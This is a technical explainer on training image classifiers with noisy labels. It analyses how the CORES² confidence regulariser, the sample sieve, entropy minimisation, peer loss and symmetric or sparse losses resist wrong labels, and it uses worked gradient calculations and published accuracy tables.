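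The regulariser also strengthens labels that agree with the prediction. Such a label widens the gap between the top class and a rival at the rate 1 + (β − 1)(p − q), where q is now the rival's probability. For p = 0.97 and q = 0.01, the rate is 0.04 under plain cross-entropy and 1.96 at β = 2. At β = 2, the regulariser therefore swaps the strengths of agreeing and contradicting labels.

The swap matters for groups of similar images. Suppose a network gives a group of cat pictures 0.97 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", and the labels are 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". Averaged over the group, plain cross-entropy closes the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits at a rate of 0.76, which moves the prediction back towards the 60/40 split in the noisy labels. At β = 2, the gap widens at a rate of 1.16 and the network becomes more confident in "cat".

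For an isolated image, however, β = 2 only delays memorisation. The rate 1 − (p − q) is small for a confident prediction but never zero, and it grows as the prediction weakens. With two classes and p = 0.97 at the start, the wrong label takes about eight times as long to bring p down to one half as it does under plain cross-entropy, and about 127 times as long if p starts at 0.999.

A larger β can cancel the label's pull completely. The gap stops closing when p − q reaches 1/(β − 1), and above that point it widens despite the contradicting label. Cheng and colleagues suggest β = 2 for ten classes and β = 20 for a hundred. At β = 20 the threshold is a lead of only 0.053, so training can push the network's probability for a class towards 1 even if that class was barely ahead. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, they raised β only to 0.4. That gives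 little protection, since a contradicting label still has a pull of 1.58 in the 0.97 case.

### Confident mistakes

The formula doesn't depend on whether the given label is true, so the regulariser preserves whatever the network already predicts, right or wrong. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 for a picture of a cat, the correct label "cat" closes the gap at 0.04 when β = 2, just as a wrong label would if the network were equally confident in the right answer.

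With a confidence term, even a majority of correct labels may fail to correct a confident mistake. Suppose there are two balanced classes, and 80% of a group of near-identical cat pictures are labelled correctly, but the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. At β = 2, each correct label closes the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits at a rate of 0.2, while each wrong label widens it at 1.8. On average the gap widens at 0.2 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the network becomes more confident in its mistake. Plain cross-entropy would close the gap at 1.4. At β = 2, the gap closes on average only if the network's probability for "dog" is below 0.8.

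The outcome depends on what the network has learned before the regulariser becomes strong. In CIFAR experiments with instance-dependent noise, Cheng and colleagues trained for ten epochs with plain cross-entropy, then raised β steadily from 0 to 2 over the next thirty. Until β passed 1, about halfway through, a contradicting label still pulled harder on confident predictions than on uncertain ones. This schedule makes sense if the network learns mostly true classes in the first epochs, but it would preserve the network's errors if the network first learned a wrong rule, for example because most labels in some group of images are wrong.

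Because the result depends on the starting point, the best solution is also hard to find. Zhu and colleagues note that the regulariser has a theoretical guarantee, but that the guaranteed optimum is hard to reach in real training because the problem is highly non-convex. In the cat picture example, gradient descent ends at one of two opposite confident predictions, depending on which side of 0.8 it starts.

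Researchers who trust their labels design confidence terms differently. Huang and colleagues reward the top probability, with a weight of at most 1, to make hesitant predictions sharper. They prove that a contradicting label always closes the gap under this reward. For p = 0.97 and q = 0.01, the full weight reduces the rate at which the gap closes only from 1.96 to 1.92. A model trained with their term would correct its confident mistakes well but have almost no protection against wrong labels.

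### Comparison with entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation, the more common way to reward confidence, also ignores which class the model predicts. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out that with two classes, entropy depends on the size of the logit but not its sign, so two equally confident models with opposite predictions have the same entropy.

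With two classes and top probability p, a label that contradicts the prediction narrows the gap between the two logits at a rate of 2p under plain cross-entropy. The regulariser widens the gap at a rate of β(2p − 1), and entropy minimisation widens it at 2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)) times its weight. The table shows the weight each term needs to cancel the label's pull.

| Top probability p | Pull of the label | Counter-push of entropy, weight 1 | Entropy weight needed | β needed |
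|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.09 | 21.8 | 2.0 |

With equal weights, entropy minimisation and the regulariser push about equally hard on predictions near an even split. The push from entropy minimisation peaks at a probability of about 0.82 and then fades, so it is weak for predictions it has already made confident. The regulariser's push keeps growing with confidence and levels off at β.

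Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, call this fading "reward collapse". They study models that adapt to unlabelled data, and they rescale the gradient to give the most certain examples more influence. Rescaling would presumably make a model more resistant to wrong labels, but also make its confident mistakes harder to correct.

Cheng and colleagues also compare the two terms, but they take gradients with respect to the probability instead of the logits. For two equally common classes and β = 2, they show that the regulariser has the larger gradient. At p = 0.95, the gradient's magnitude is 18.9 for the regulariser and 2.9 for entropy. The ratio is the same in logits, so the regulariser's gradient is still the larger one. But using p hides the fact that entropy's gradient with respect to the logits fades as p approaches 1. Entropy's gradient with respect to p grows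 without limit, but a network changes its probabilities through the logits, and softmax multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), which shrinks faster than the gradient grows.

A loss can also weaken the pull of wrong labels without rewarding confidence. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026), on the fine-tuning of language models, analyses a loss that multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by q raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, the gap closes at a rate of q(1 + p − q), or about 0.02 for p = 0.97 and q = 0.01, which is even slower than with the regulariser at β = 2. But the rate is also only 0.1 for a uniform prediction over ten classes, so this loss slows all learning at the start, when the network has no useful predictions to protect from wrong labels.

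### What the calculation leaves out

The gap calculation's most important omission is that all images share the network's weights, so an update for one image changes the logits of others. The size of that change depends on how similarly the weights affect the two images. The analysis by Huang and colleagues and the proof of Theorem 1 both include this similarity, but the gap calculation sets it to zero between different images.

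Parameter sharing between examples can strengthen this protection. Under plain cross-entropy, clean examples contribute almost no gradient once the network fits them. At β = 2, their gradients stay at nearly full strength, and their effect partly carries over to mislabelled images that resemble them. The network may then keep classifying a mislabelled cat correctly if the training set has many correctly labelled cats, even though it would eventually learn the wrong label if trained on that image alone.

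Shared features can also spread mistakes. If the network confidently classifies dark pictures of cats as dogs, the regulariser strengthens the features that produce that answer, and other dark pictures share those features. Which effect is larger depends on how well the network separates the images, which can't be predicted from the formula.

Unequal label frequencies also change the rates. The gap closes faster by β times the difference between the top class's share of the labels and the given label's share. If the top class makes up 15% of the labels and the given label 5%, the rate at β = 2 for p = 0.97 and q = 0.01 rises from 0.04 to 0.24. Labels from rare classes therefore pull harder, whether they are right or wrong.

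The reward for confidence has no theoretical limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. However, Cheng and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to each probability inside the regulariser's logarithm to keep the computation stable, so the reward levels off once the probabilities of the losing classes fall well below 10⁻⁸. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, also counteracts the growth of the logits. Both effects may leave trained networks less confident than the theory suggests.

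## What the confidence regulariser guarantees and how it performed

The gap-closing rates describe single images, but Cheng and colleagues also prove a result about whole datasets. For suitable values of β, the classifier that minimises the regularised loss on noisy labels also minimises plain cross-entropy on clean labels. In their tests, the full method beat cross-entropy by up to 41 percentage points, but much of the gain came from two other techniques used alongside the confidence term.

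### Splitting the noisy loss

Suppose annotators label 90% of cats and 70% of dogs correctly and confuse the rest with each other. Theorem 3 of Cheng and colleagues splits the average regularised loss on such labels into three parts:

- the clean loss, multiplied by the share of correct labels in the worst-labelled class, here 0.7
- an extra clean loss for the better-labelled classes, here with a weight of 0.2 for cats, so that a cat counts for 0.9 in total and a dog for 0.7
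- a remainder, which contains the losses on wrong labels and the regulariser.

The remainder weights the loss on a wrong label *j* by Uⱼ(x) − βπⱼ, where Uⱼ(x) is the chance that annotators give image x the label *j* and πⱼ is the share of training labels that are *j*. For the true class, U is the image's chance of a correct label minus the average chance for its class.

Only the remainder depends on β. At β = 0 the weights on wrong labels are positive, so giving those labels some probability lowers the loss. A large enough β makes the weights zero or negative, and predicting wrong labels then no longer lowers the loss.

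The extra weight for cats is harmless if every picture clearly shows one animal. But suppose a blurred picture shows a dog with probability 0.55 and a cat with probability 0.45. The dog's weight is 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 and the cat's is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, so the loss favours "cat". Theorem 4, the main guarantee, therefore assumes that the input determines the clean label. It also assumes that the true class is the most likely given label for every input.

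Under these assumptions, minimising the regularised noisy loss is equivalent to minimising the clean loss if β lies in a certain range. The lower limit is the largest value of Uⱼ(x)/πⱼ over all images and classes. The upper limit is the smallest value of

(Tᵢᵢ(x) − Tᵢⱼ(x)) / (πᵢ − πⱼ)

over all images and all pairs of classes in which *i* is the more common label. Tᵢⱼ(x) is the chance that image x gets the label *j* if its true class is *i*.

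### The range of β in a two-class example

Take two equally common classes with 30% symmetric noise. If the network gives the true class of an image the probability *p*, the average regularised loss is

−(0.7 − β/2) ln *p* − (0.3 − β/2) ln(1 − *p*)

| β | Weight on the true label's loss | Weight on the wrong label's loss | Prediction that training moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | *p* = 0.70 |
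| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | *p* = 0.786 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 | *p* = 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | *p* = 1 |
| 1.4 | 0 | −0.40 | *p* = 1 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.70 | *p* = 1 from above 0.3, *p* = 0 from below |

At β = 0.6, the loss on the wrong label cancels out, so the noisy loss is exactly 0.4 times the clean loss. This value of β is also the lower limit in Theorem 4, 0.3/0.5. There is no upper limit on β because the two labels are equally common.

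For every β above 0.6, the loss has no lower bound, because ln(1 − *p*) goes to minus infinity as *p* approaches 1. This causes little trouble up to β = 1.4, because reducing the loss moves the prediction towards the true class from any starting point. Above 1.4, the loss falls without limit as *p* approaches either 0 or 1. At β = 2 it peaks at *p* = 0.3, so a network that starts below 0.3 is trained towards full confidence in the wrong class.

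A loss that can decrease without bound has no minimum, so a theorem about minimising it needs a limit on how large individual losses can get. The proof assumes that a confident mistake has a fixed, finite loss. In the code, the 10⁻⁸ inside the regulariser's logarithm imposes such a limit by capping each loss in the regulariser at about 18.4. It also prevents the code from taking the logarithm of zero. With this cap and β = 2, the example has one minimum of about −12.3 near *p* = 1 and another of about −4.9 near *p* = 0. The lower minimum is the correct one, as the theorem guarantees, but gradient descent can still end in the other.

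This may explain why larger values of β don't work better in practice. Cheng and colleagues plotted the losses of CIFAR-10 examples for β = 0.5, 2 and 10. Clean and mislabelled examples separated well at β = 2 but overlapped at 0.5 and 10. The theorem allows β = 10 when labels are balanced. In the two-class example, however, the threshold between right and wrong outcomes rises from 0.3 at β = 2 to 0.48 at β = 10, so more of the network's early mistakes become permanent.

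With unbalanced classes, the upper limit on the regulariser's weight also matters. Suppose 80% of the pictures show cats and the noise is still 30%, so that 62% of the labels are "cat". The weight must then be between 0.79 and 1.67. Above 1.67, the regulariser penalises predictions of the common label so strongly that predicting "dog" for a picture of a cat lowers the loss.

Uneven noise can leave no valid β. If there are equal numbers of daylight and dusk pictures, and annotators mislabel 15% of the daylight pictures and 45% of the dusk pictures, the lower limit in this example rises to 1.18 and the upper limit falls to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable β may exist for images with extreme noise and suggest removing such images.

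### Confidence is guaranteed, accuracy was never lost

In the two-class example, plain cross-entropy already gives the true class a probability of 0.7, so its top class is correct. The same holds in every case that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because under them the true class is the most likely label. The regulariser therefore raises the confidence of a prediction that was already correct.

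Networks lose accuracy to label noise by fitting individual labels in a finite training set. Theorem 4 is about average losses over unlimited data, so it doesn't address this problem directly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the regularised loss on a real dataset is likely to give a worse solution than the theorem suggests.

They trace the problem to variance. On clean labels, the best classifier has the same low loss on every example. On noisy labels, its loss has a variance of ε(1 − ε) times the square of the gap between the smallest and largest possible loss, where ε is the noise rate. At 30% noise, the standard deviation is 0.46 of that gap. The loss for a confident correct prediction is lower than for a confident wrong one by only 0.4 of the gap on average, so a single label is weak evidence of which is better, and the network has to average over many similar images.

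The method can also work outside the range in Theorem 4. Under 30% pair-flip noise with ten balanced classes, the lower limit on β is 0.3/0.1 = 3, but the suggested β is 2. At β = 2, the loss drives eight of the ten probabilities to zero and splits the rest 5 to 1 in favour of the true class. The model then still predicts the correct class, but with confidence 0.83 instead of 1.

### The sample sieve

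Because of the variance, Cheng and colleagues combine the regulariser with a procedure they call a sample sieve. They use the partly trained network to find examples whose labels look wrong, and they stop training on those labels. They call the whole method CORES².

The sieve keeps an example if the loss on its given label is below a threshold, which is the average loss over all possible labels for the same image. The regulariser and the logarithm of the summed exponentials each add the same amount to both sides, so they cancel out. The sieve therefore keeps an example if the logit of its given label is above the image's average logit. For the cat picture, the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", so the average is 1. The sieve keeps the picture if its label is "cat" and removes it if the label is "horse" or "dog", whose logit equals the average.

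Each image has its own threshold, so nobody has to know the noise rate. The sieve runs again at every epoch, so an example it removed can return if the network's prediction changes. In the CIFAR experiments, the sieve started at epoch 30 of 100.

Theorem 2 states that the sieve never removes a correct label if the network gives the true class a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The sieve compares the label's probability with the geometric mean of the other classes' probabilities, which can't exceed their ordinary average. If the true class has a probability above 1/K, that average is below 1/K, so the label is kept. With ten classes, a correct label is kept at any probability above 0.1.

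The theorem doesn't guarantee that the sieve catches wrong labels, and the sieve can miss many when the network is uncertain. Suppose the network gives a picture 0.9 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.0025 for each of eight other classes. The sieve's threshold is the geometric mean of all ten, about 0.006, so it would accept the label "dog" even though "cat" has eleven times the probability. If the network instead gives "cat" nearly all the probability and splits the rest equally among the other classes, "dog" falls below the threshold. Confidence therefore helps the sieve, and under the conditions of Theorem 4, with unlimited capacity and enough data, the sieve separates clean and mislabelled examples perfectly.

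If the network is confident that a cat is a dog, the sieve deletes a correct "cat" label and keeps a wrong "dog" label. The remaining examples can also be a biased sample, because instance-dependent noise affects difficult images more often. Cheng and colleagues derive a correction that would give under-represented images more weight, but they warn that errors in estimating these weights may lower performance.

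An optional last step, consistency training, can still use the removed images without their labels. It trains the network to make similar predictions for each image and an altered version of it.

### Results on noisy image datasets

The main tests used ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial instance-dependent noise. Each image had its own probability of a wrong label, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the noise rate with a standard deviation of 0.1. Random weights on the image's features then determined which wrong classes were likely. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Co-teaching is an older method in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other.

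| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.16% | 75.16% | 44.64% | 25.29% |
| Co-teaching | 88.66% | 69.50% | 34.61% | 7.07% |
| Peer loss | 89.33% | 81.09% | 73.73% | 33.61% |
| Regulariser and sieve | 89.50% | 82.84% | 79.66% | 37.85% |
| Regulariser, sieve and consistency training | 95.42% | 88.45% | 85.53% | 63.08% |

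The largest gains came at 60% noise, where the theorem's assumptions probably fail for most images. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image as features, the random sums differ so much between classes that nearly all of an image's errors should go to a single wrong class. About 84% of the images have a flip probability above one half, so their most likely label would be wrong. The network can presumably still learn the true classes because different images of cats get different wrong labels. Theorem 4 can't explain the gains because it doesn't cover images whose most likely label is wrong.

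Clothing1M tests the method on real labelling errors. Cross-entropy reached 68.94% and CORES² 73.24%, both at their best epoch. The best of the other methods, an information-based loss called L_DMI, reached 72.46%. The CORES² run used no consistency training, but it used batches with balanced labels and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Cheng and colleagues note that the dataset violates their second assumption, because annotators confuse "knitwear" and "sweater" too often. The confidence term may have contributed little to the 4.3-point gain over cross-entropy, because its weight β was only 0.4 and it was switched on after 80 of 120 epochs.

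### How much the confidence term contributes

Cheng's team compared the regulariser with entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10. At 40% symmetric noise, accuracy was 81.88% with cross-entropy, 83.84% with entropy minimisation and 88.29% with the regulariser. But all six of the regulariser's scores, at different noise rates and types, are identical to those in another table for the regulariser and sieve together. The 88.29% was therefore probably achieved with the sieve as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the regulariser alone is better than entropy minimisation.

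A separate experiment added the parts one by one:

| Parts used | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 30% pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 81.44% | 74.63% | 87.27% |
| Sieve | 86.98% | 78.36% | 88.51% |
| Sieve and regulariser | 88.29% | 82.10% | 90.53% |
| Sieve, regulariser and consistency training | 93.76% | 89.78% | 94.67% |

At 40% symmetric noise, the sieve added 5.5 points, the regulariser 1.3 and consistency training another 5.5. At 60%, the regulariser added 3.7 points, but consistency training still added twice as much. On CIFAR-100 with 60% instance-dependent noise, the full method beat cross-entropy by 38 points, 25 of which came from consistency training.

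Other methods that use unlabelled images in a comparable way reach similar accuracy. DivideMix, which treats suspicious examples as unlabelled, scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10 when half the labels were redrawn at random, compared with 94.5% for CORES² with consistency training.

The order in which researchers add the parts affects each part's apparent contribution. A regulariser added after the sieve has fewer wrong labels left to resist. Zhu and colleagues tested it without the sieve, in one run per noise rate on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise:

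| Noise rate | Cross-entropy | With the regulariser | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.47% | 91.85% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 82.56% | 84.41% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 64.65% | 78.74% | 14.1 |

This comparison is the best available evidence for the confidence term itself. Both columns report results from the epoch that scored best on the clean test set, so cross-entropy already benefits from ideal early stopping. The 14-point gain at 60% noise is much larger than the usual differences between runs, but a single run is weak evidence for the smaller gains.

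The headline result is also smaller in the same paper. At 60% noise, averaged over five runs, cross-entropy reached 59.75% accuracy and CORES² without consistency training reached 77.68%, a lead of 18 points. Cheng and colleagues reported a lead of 35 points, mostly because their cross-entropy baseline was lower, at 44.64%.

Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence that the regulariser reduces memorisation. They plotted the losses of clean and mislabelled training examples at the end of training. With cross-entropy and the sieve, the two groups overlapped because the network had overfitted. With the regulariser, they formed two distinct clusters, which means most mislabelled examples kept a high loss on their wrong labels. The paper doesn't report what share of the wrong labels was memorised, or compare runs that reached equal confidence in different ways. The regulariser clearly slowed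 the fitting of wrong labels in these runs, but this could be partly because of the larger gradients on clean examples.

### Later comparisons

Newer comparisons find a modest advantage for CORES² at 40% instance-dependent noise. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 77.00% with the baseline loss, 81.53% with peer loss and 82.99% with CORES². Me-Momentum and WarPI did better, at 86.66% and 87.57%. The CORES² figure probably reflects the regulariser and sieve alone. The paper marks it with the star that originally stood for consistency training, but it is close to the original result without that training (82.84%) and far from the one with it (88.45%).

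Stopping early recovers a good part of that advantage. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise and plain cross-entropy. The network's accuracy peaked at 80.86%, and was 80.49% when training was stopped by a rule that needs no held-out labels. The two papers used separate training runs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but CORES² without consistency training seems only about two points better than cross-entropy stopped at the right time. Zhu's single run at this noise rate gave almost the same difference for the regulariser.

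The gains are also modest with human errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which relabel CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using human annotators. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, *ε-Softmax* (2025) reported 77.69% accuracy for cross-entropy and 82.00% for peer loss, averaged over five runs at the best epoch. On CIFAR-100N, the scores were 55.50% and 57.59%. Because these results are for peer loss, they don't show whether a higher β would help or hurt with human labels.

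Most of the tests with instance-dependent noise generated it in the same way, and a method's ranking can depend on how the noise is generated. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, blurred, distorted or otherwise degraded the inputs and had a group of classifiers label them. They built 90 settings this way from two image datasets and one table of personal data. In some settings, Co-teaching and DivideMix failed in ways that didn't appear at similar noise rates when the errors came from unreliable labellers. A good result for CORES² on noise generated with random pixel weights may therefore not carry over to errors caused by blur or poor lighting.

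*Mitigating the Impact of False Negatives in Dense Retrieval* (Wang, Zhang and Nguyen, 2024) extends the regulariser beyond image classification to search systems that represent questions and text passages as vectors. These systems learn from passages marked relevant or irrelevant, and annotators often miss relevant ones. Wang and colleagues simulated this error by relabelling some relevant passages as irrelevant. The losses of these passages were hard to distinguish from those of truly irrelevant ones, but adding the confidence term separated the two groups more clearly. The full system beat earlier retrieval systems on three datasets, but it also filters out suspicious passages, so this comparison again does not isolate the effect of the confidence term.

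### Correcting for uneven noise

Instance-dependent noise makes a peer-loss classifier learn less from groups of images with many wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues bound the damage for two classes and a loss that counts errors. The share of wrong predictions is at most

2(ε₊ + ε₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋) + 2|*p* − 0.5|

where e₊ and e₋ are the average label error rates of the two classes, ε₊ and ε₋ are limits on the average deviation from these rates, and *p* is the share of images in one class.

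Suppose the classes are balanced and annotators mislabel half the images of each class at a rate of 20% and the other half at 30%. The bound is then 40%. With rates of 10% and 40%, the bound is 120%, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the noise becomes more uneven, although these are worst cases and real classifiers usually do far better.

Their remedy, covariance-assisted learning (CAL), estimates how strongly the noise rate and the loss vary together and subtracts the effect. They first train a network with the confidence regulariser for 65 epochs. They keep an example's given label if its adjusted loss is low and otherwise replace it with the network's prediction. They then compare these estimated labels with the given ones to find which images are more likely to be mislabelled, and use the result in a second training run of 100 epochs to restore the weight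 of noisy groups. If 90% of the estimated labels are correct, the bound for noise rates of 20% and 30% falls from 40% to 8%.

The improvement in practice was smaller. At 60% noise on CIFAR-10, CAL raised accuracy from 77.68% with CORES² to 79.82%, with standard deviations above two points for both. Accuracy rose from 38.55% to 43.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.24% to 74.17% on Clothing1M. Without the confidence term, the correction gave mixed results in single runs on CIFAR-10. It was more accurate than plain cross-entropy at 20% noise (92.10% against 90.47%) and at 60% (73.55% against 64.65%), but at 40% it reached 78.49%, four points below cross-entropy.

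### Rare images and small groups

Average accuracy can hide large differences between common and rare kinds of image. Liu proved that peer loss has a substantial chance of pushing the prediction for a rarely seen input to the wrong label, because it favours whichever label is more common among the input's few copies than in the whole dataset.

Peer loss still helps on average. For inputs that appear three times, with 30% label noise and balanced classes, a network that reproduces each input's label shares is wrong 30% of the time, while a network trained with peer loss is wrong on 22% of the inputs. But the peer-loss network's errors are concentrated on fewer inputs. If two of an input's three labels are wrong, the first network is wrong two-thirds of the time and the peer-loss network is always wrong.

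A small group in the data, such as an ethnic minority in a set of medical images, therefore has a higher risk of confident mistakes. At 30% label noise, the error rate is 22% for kinds of image with three examples and 5% for those with fifteen. At 40% noise, these rates rise to 35% and 21%. Liu adds that rare inputs may have more label errors because they are harder to recognise. If annotators mislabel most of a group's images in the same way, more examples from the same annotators make the wrong outcome more likely.

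Peer loss affects a rare class differently from a rare kind of image. Suppose 80% of the images belong to one class, the noise rate is 30% and an input has five copies. The common label makes up 62% of all labels, so peer loss favours it only if at least four of the five copies have it. Peer loss therefore favours the wrong label for 47% of such inputs from the common class, but only 3% of those from the rare class. This makes a small group whose members mostly belong to the common class especially exposed to these errors.

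These calculations treat each kind of image separately. A real network shares its weights between images, so a small group can benefit from features learned on a larger one, or inherit its mistakes. Liu doesn't measure accuracy for small groups in trained networks, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. He expects the same weakness in methods that delete suspicious examples, since a few misleading labels can make the correct one look wrong. He suggests collecting several labels for each rare input instead of dropping it.

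## Why outputs with a fixed level of confidence tolerate noise

A second line of theory links confidence to label noise without using peer loss. If a network gives every image the same set of probabilities and varies only which class gets each one, symmetric noise can't change which classifier has the lowest expected loss. This holds whether the fixed level of confidence is high or low. However, the result assumes unlimited data, and networks trained on this principle can still memorise wrong labels.

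### The symmetric condition

A loss function is symmetric if the losses over all possible labels add up to the same constant, C, for every prediction. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that such a loss tolerates symmetric noise, meaning that the classifier with the lowest expected loss on noisy labels also has the lowest expected loss on clean ones.

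The proof takes one step. Let L be the loss on the true class, K the number of classes and η the noise rate. The given label is the true class with probability 1 − η and each other class with probability η/(K − 1). The losses on the other classes add up to C − L, so the expected loss on the given label is

(1 − η)L + (C − L)η/(K − 1) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L + ηC/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every classifier, and the only other effect of noise is to multiply the clean loss by a constant. That constant is positive if η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. With three classes and 30% noise, the constant is 0.55.

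The 0-1 loss is 0 if the top class matches the label and 1 otherwise. Every prediction matches exactly one label, so its losses add up to K − 1. Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label vector, which gives 2 − 2p for a label with probability p. Because the probabilities add up to one, these losses always add up to 2K − 2. The sum for cross-entropy depends on the prediction:

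| Prediction (cat, dog, horse) | Sum of 0-1 losses | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 3.35 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2 | 4 | 4.22 |
| 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 2 | 4 | 6.43 |

This is why noise penalises confidence under cross-entropy. If the picture shows a cat, moving from the second row to the third lowers the loss on the clean label from 0.41 to 0.14. With 30% label noise, the same move raises the expected loss from 0.86 to 1.04.

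The guarantee is weaker if some images have more label errors than others. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, proved that with two classes the 0-1 loss still tolerates such noise if some classifier makes no mistakes on clean labels. They also gave an example of how it can fail otherwise, in which a straight line has to separate sixteen points whose true boundary is curved. The best line gets two points wrong. A mistake at a point whose label error rate is *e* adds 1 − 2*e* to the expected number of mismatches between predictions and noisy labels. One of the two points has an error rate of 12.5%, so getting it right lowers that number by 0.75. Another line gets that point right but misclassifies three points with error rates of 40%, which raises the number by only 0.6. The line with four mistakes therefore has fewer expected mismatches than the line with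 two.

### Why mean absolute error learns slowly

The 0-1 loss is unsuitable for gradient descent because a small change to the weights usually leaves the top class, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Mean absolute error does have a gradient. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy on small networks under symmetric noise, averaging test accuracy over six runs.

| Dataset | Loss | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
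|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| MNIST | Mean absolute error | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean absolute error | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |

On MNIST, the network trained with mean absolute error lost hardly any accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell 25 points at 60% noise, although the theorem predicts no drop with unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the lowest achievable loss may be high on such datasets, or that there are too few examples.

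Training with mean absolute error is slow, and the gap calculation from the section on confidence terms shows why. If the top class has probability *p* and a contradicting label has probability *q*, mean absolute error closes the gap between their logits at a rate of 2*q*(1 + *p* − *q*), which is 2*q* times the rate under cross-entropy. For *p* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.01, the rate is 0.04, the same as with the confidence regulariser at β = 2. But for a uniform prediction over 100 classes, it is only 0.02, against 1 for cross-entropy, so the network barely learns at the start. In the *ε-Softmax* experiments on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, mean absolute error reached 5.3% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 70.8%.

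### Reordering one fixed vector

*Learning with Noisy Labels via Sparse Regularization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to make cross-entropy symmetric by restricting the network's outputs instead of changing the loss. The paper's theorem covers any loss that adds one function of the label's probability to another function of each remaining probability. If every output is a reordering of one fixed vector, summing the loss over all labels always gives the same terms in a different order. The sum is therefore constant, so the proof above applies.

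With three classes and 30% symmetric noise, the model's top class matches the given label 70% of the time when it is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong.

| Fixed probabilities | Loss if the label is the top class | Loss on any other label | Expected loss, top class right | Expected loss, top class wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.85 | 1.99 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.28 |

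The correct class has the lower expected loss in both rows. The proof requires the same confidence on every example, but that confidence need not be high. With either vector, cross-entropy can take only two values, so it is a rescaled 0-1 loss. Raising the fixed confidence increases the difference between the two values but never changes which classifier has the lowest loss.

When classifiers differ in confidence, label noise can change which one has the lower loss. Suppose one classifier gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.98 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class, while another gives 0.35 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.25 for "horse". On the clean label, their losses are 0.02 and 1.05. With 30% noise, their expected losses are 1.40 and 1.08, so the second classifier has the lower loss even though it wrongly predicts "dog". A flexible network can achieve a lower expected loss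 than both, 0.82, by learning the noisy posterior.

The theorem therefore only partly supports the idea that confidence protects against noise. It applies to the confidence regulariser, which pushes cross-entropy towards the 0-1 loss, to the extent that the regulariser makes all predictions equally confident.

### Approximating one-hot outputs

A network can't easily learn to output exact reorderings of a vector, because its output would change only when two classes swap places and the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. Zhou and colleagues instead push the outputs towards one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. They do this with two techniques, which they together call sparse regularisation.

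One method first divides the logits by a temperature below one, which raises confidence. It then adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the probabilities, each raised to a small power such as 0.1. With a power of 0.1, the sum is 1 for a one-hot output and 2.69 for a uniform prediction over three classes.

This penalty keeps pushing on predictions that are already confident. With two classes, a power of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the weight λ needed to cancel the pull of a contradicting label is between 14 and 20 for any top probability between 0.8 and 0.999. For entropy minimisation, the weight needed rises from about 4 at a top probability of 0.8 to about 145 at 0.999.

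The results on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise roughly match this calculation, although that dataset has ten classes. Networks overfitted when λ was 7 or less. They underfitted when it was 25 or 30, because with too large a weight the network lowers the penalty instead of learning the labels. A very low temperature also causes underfitting, because the gradient vanishes. Zhou and colleagues therefore start λ at 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and raise it by about 3% after every epoch. With a temperature of 0.5, λ = 5 gave about the same protection as λ = 20 without it, and higher final accuracy.

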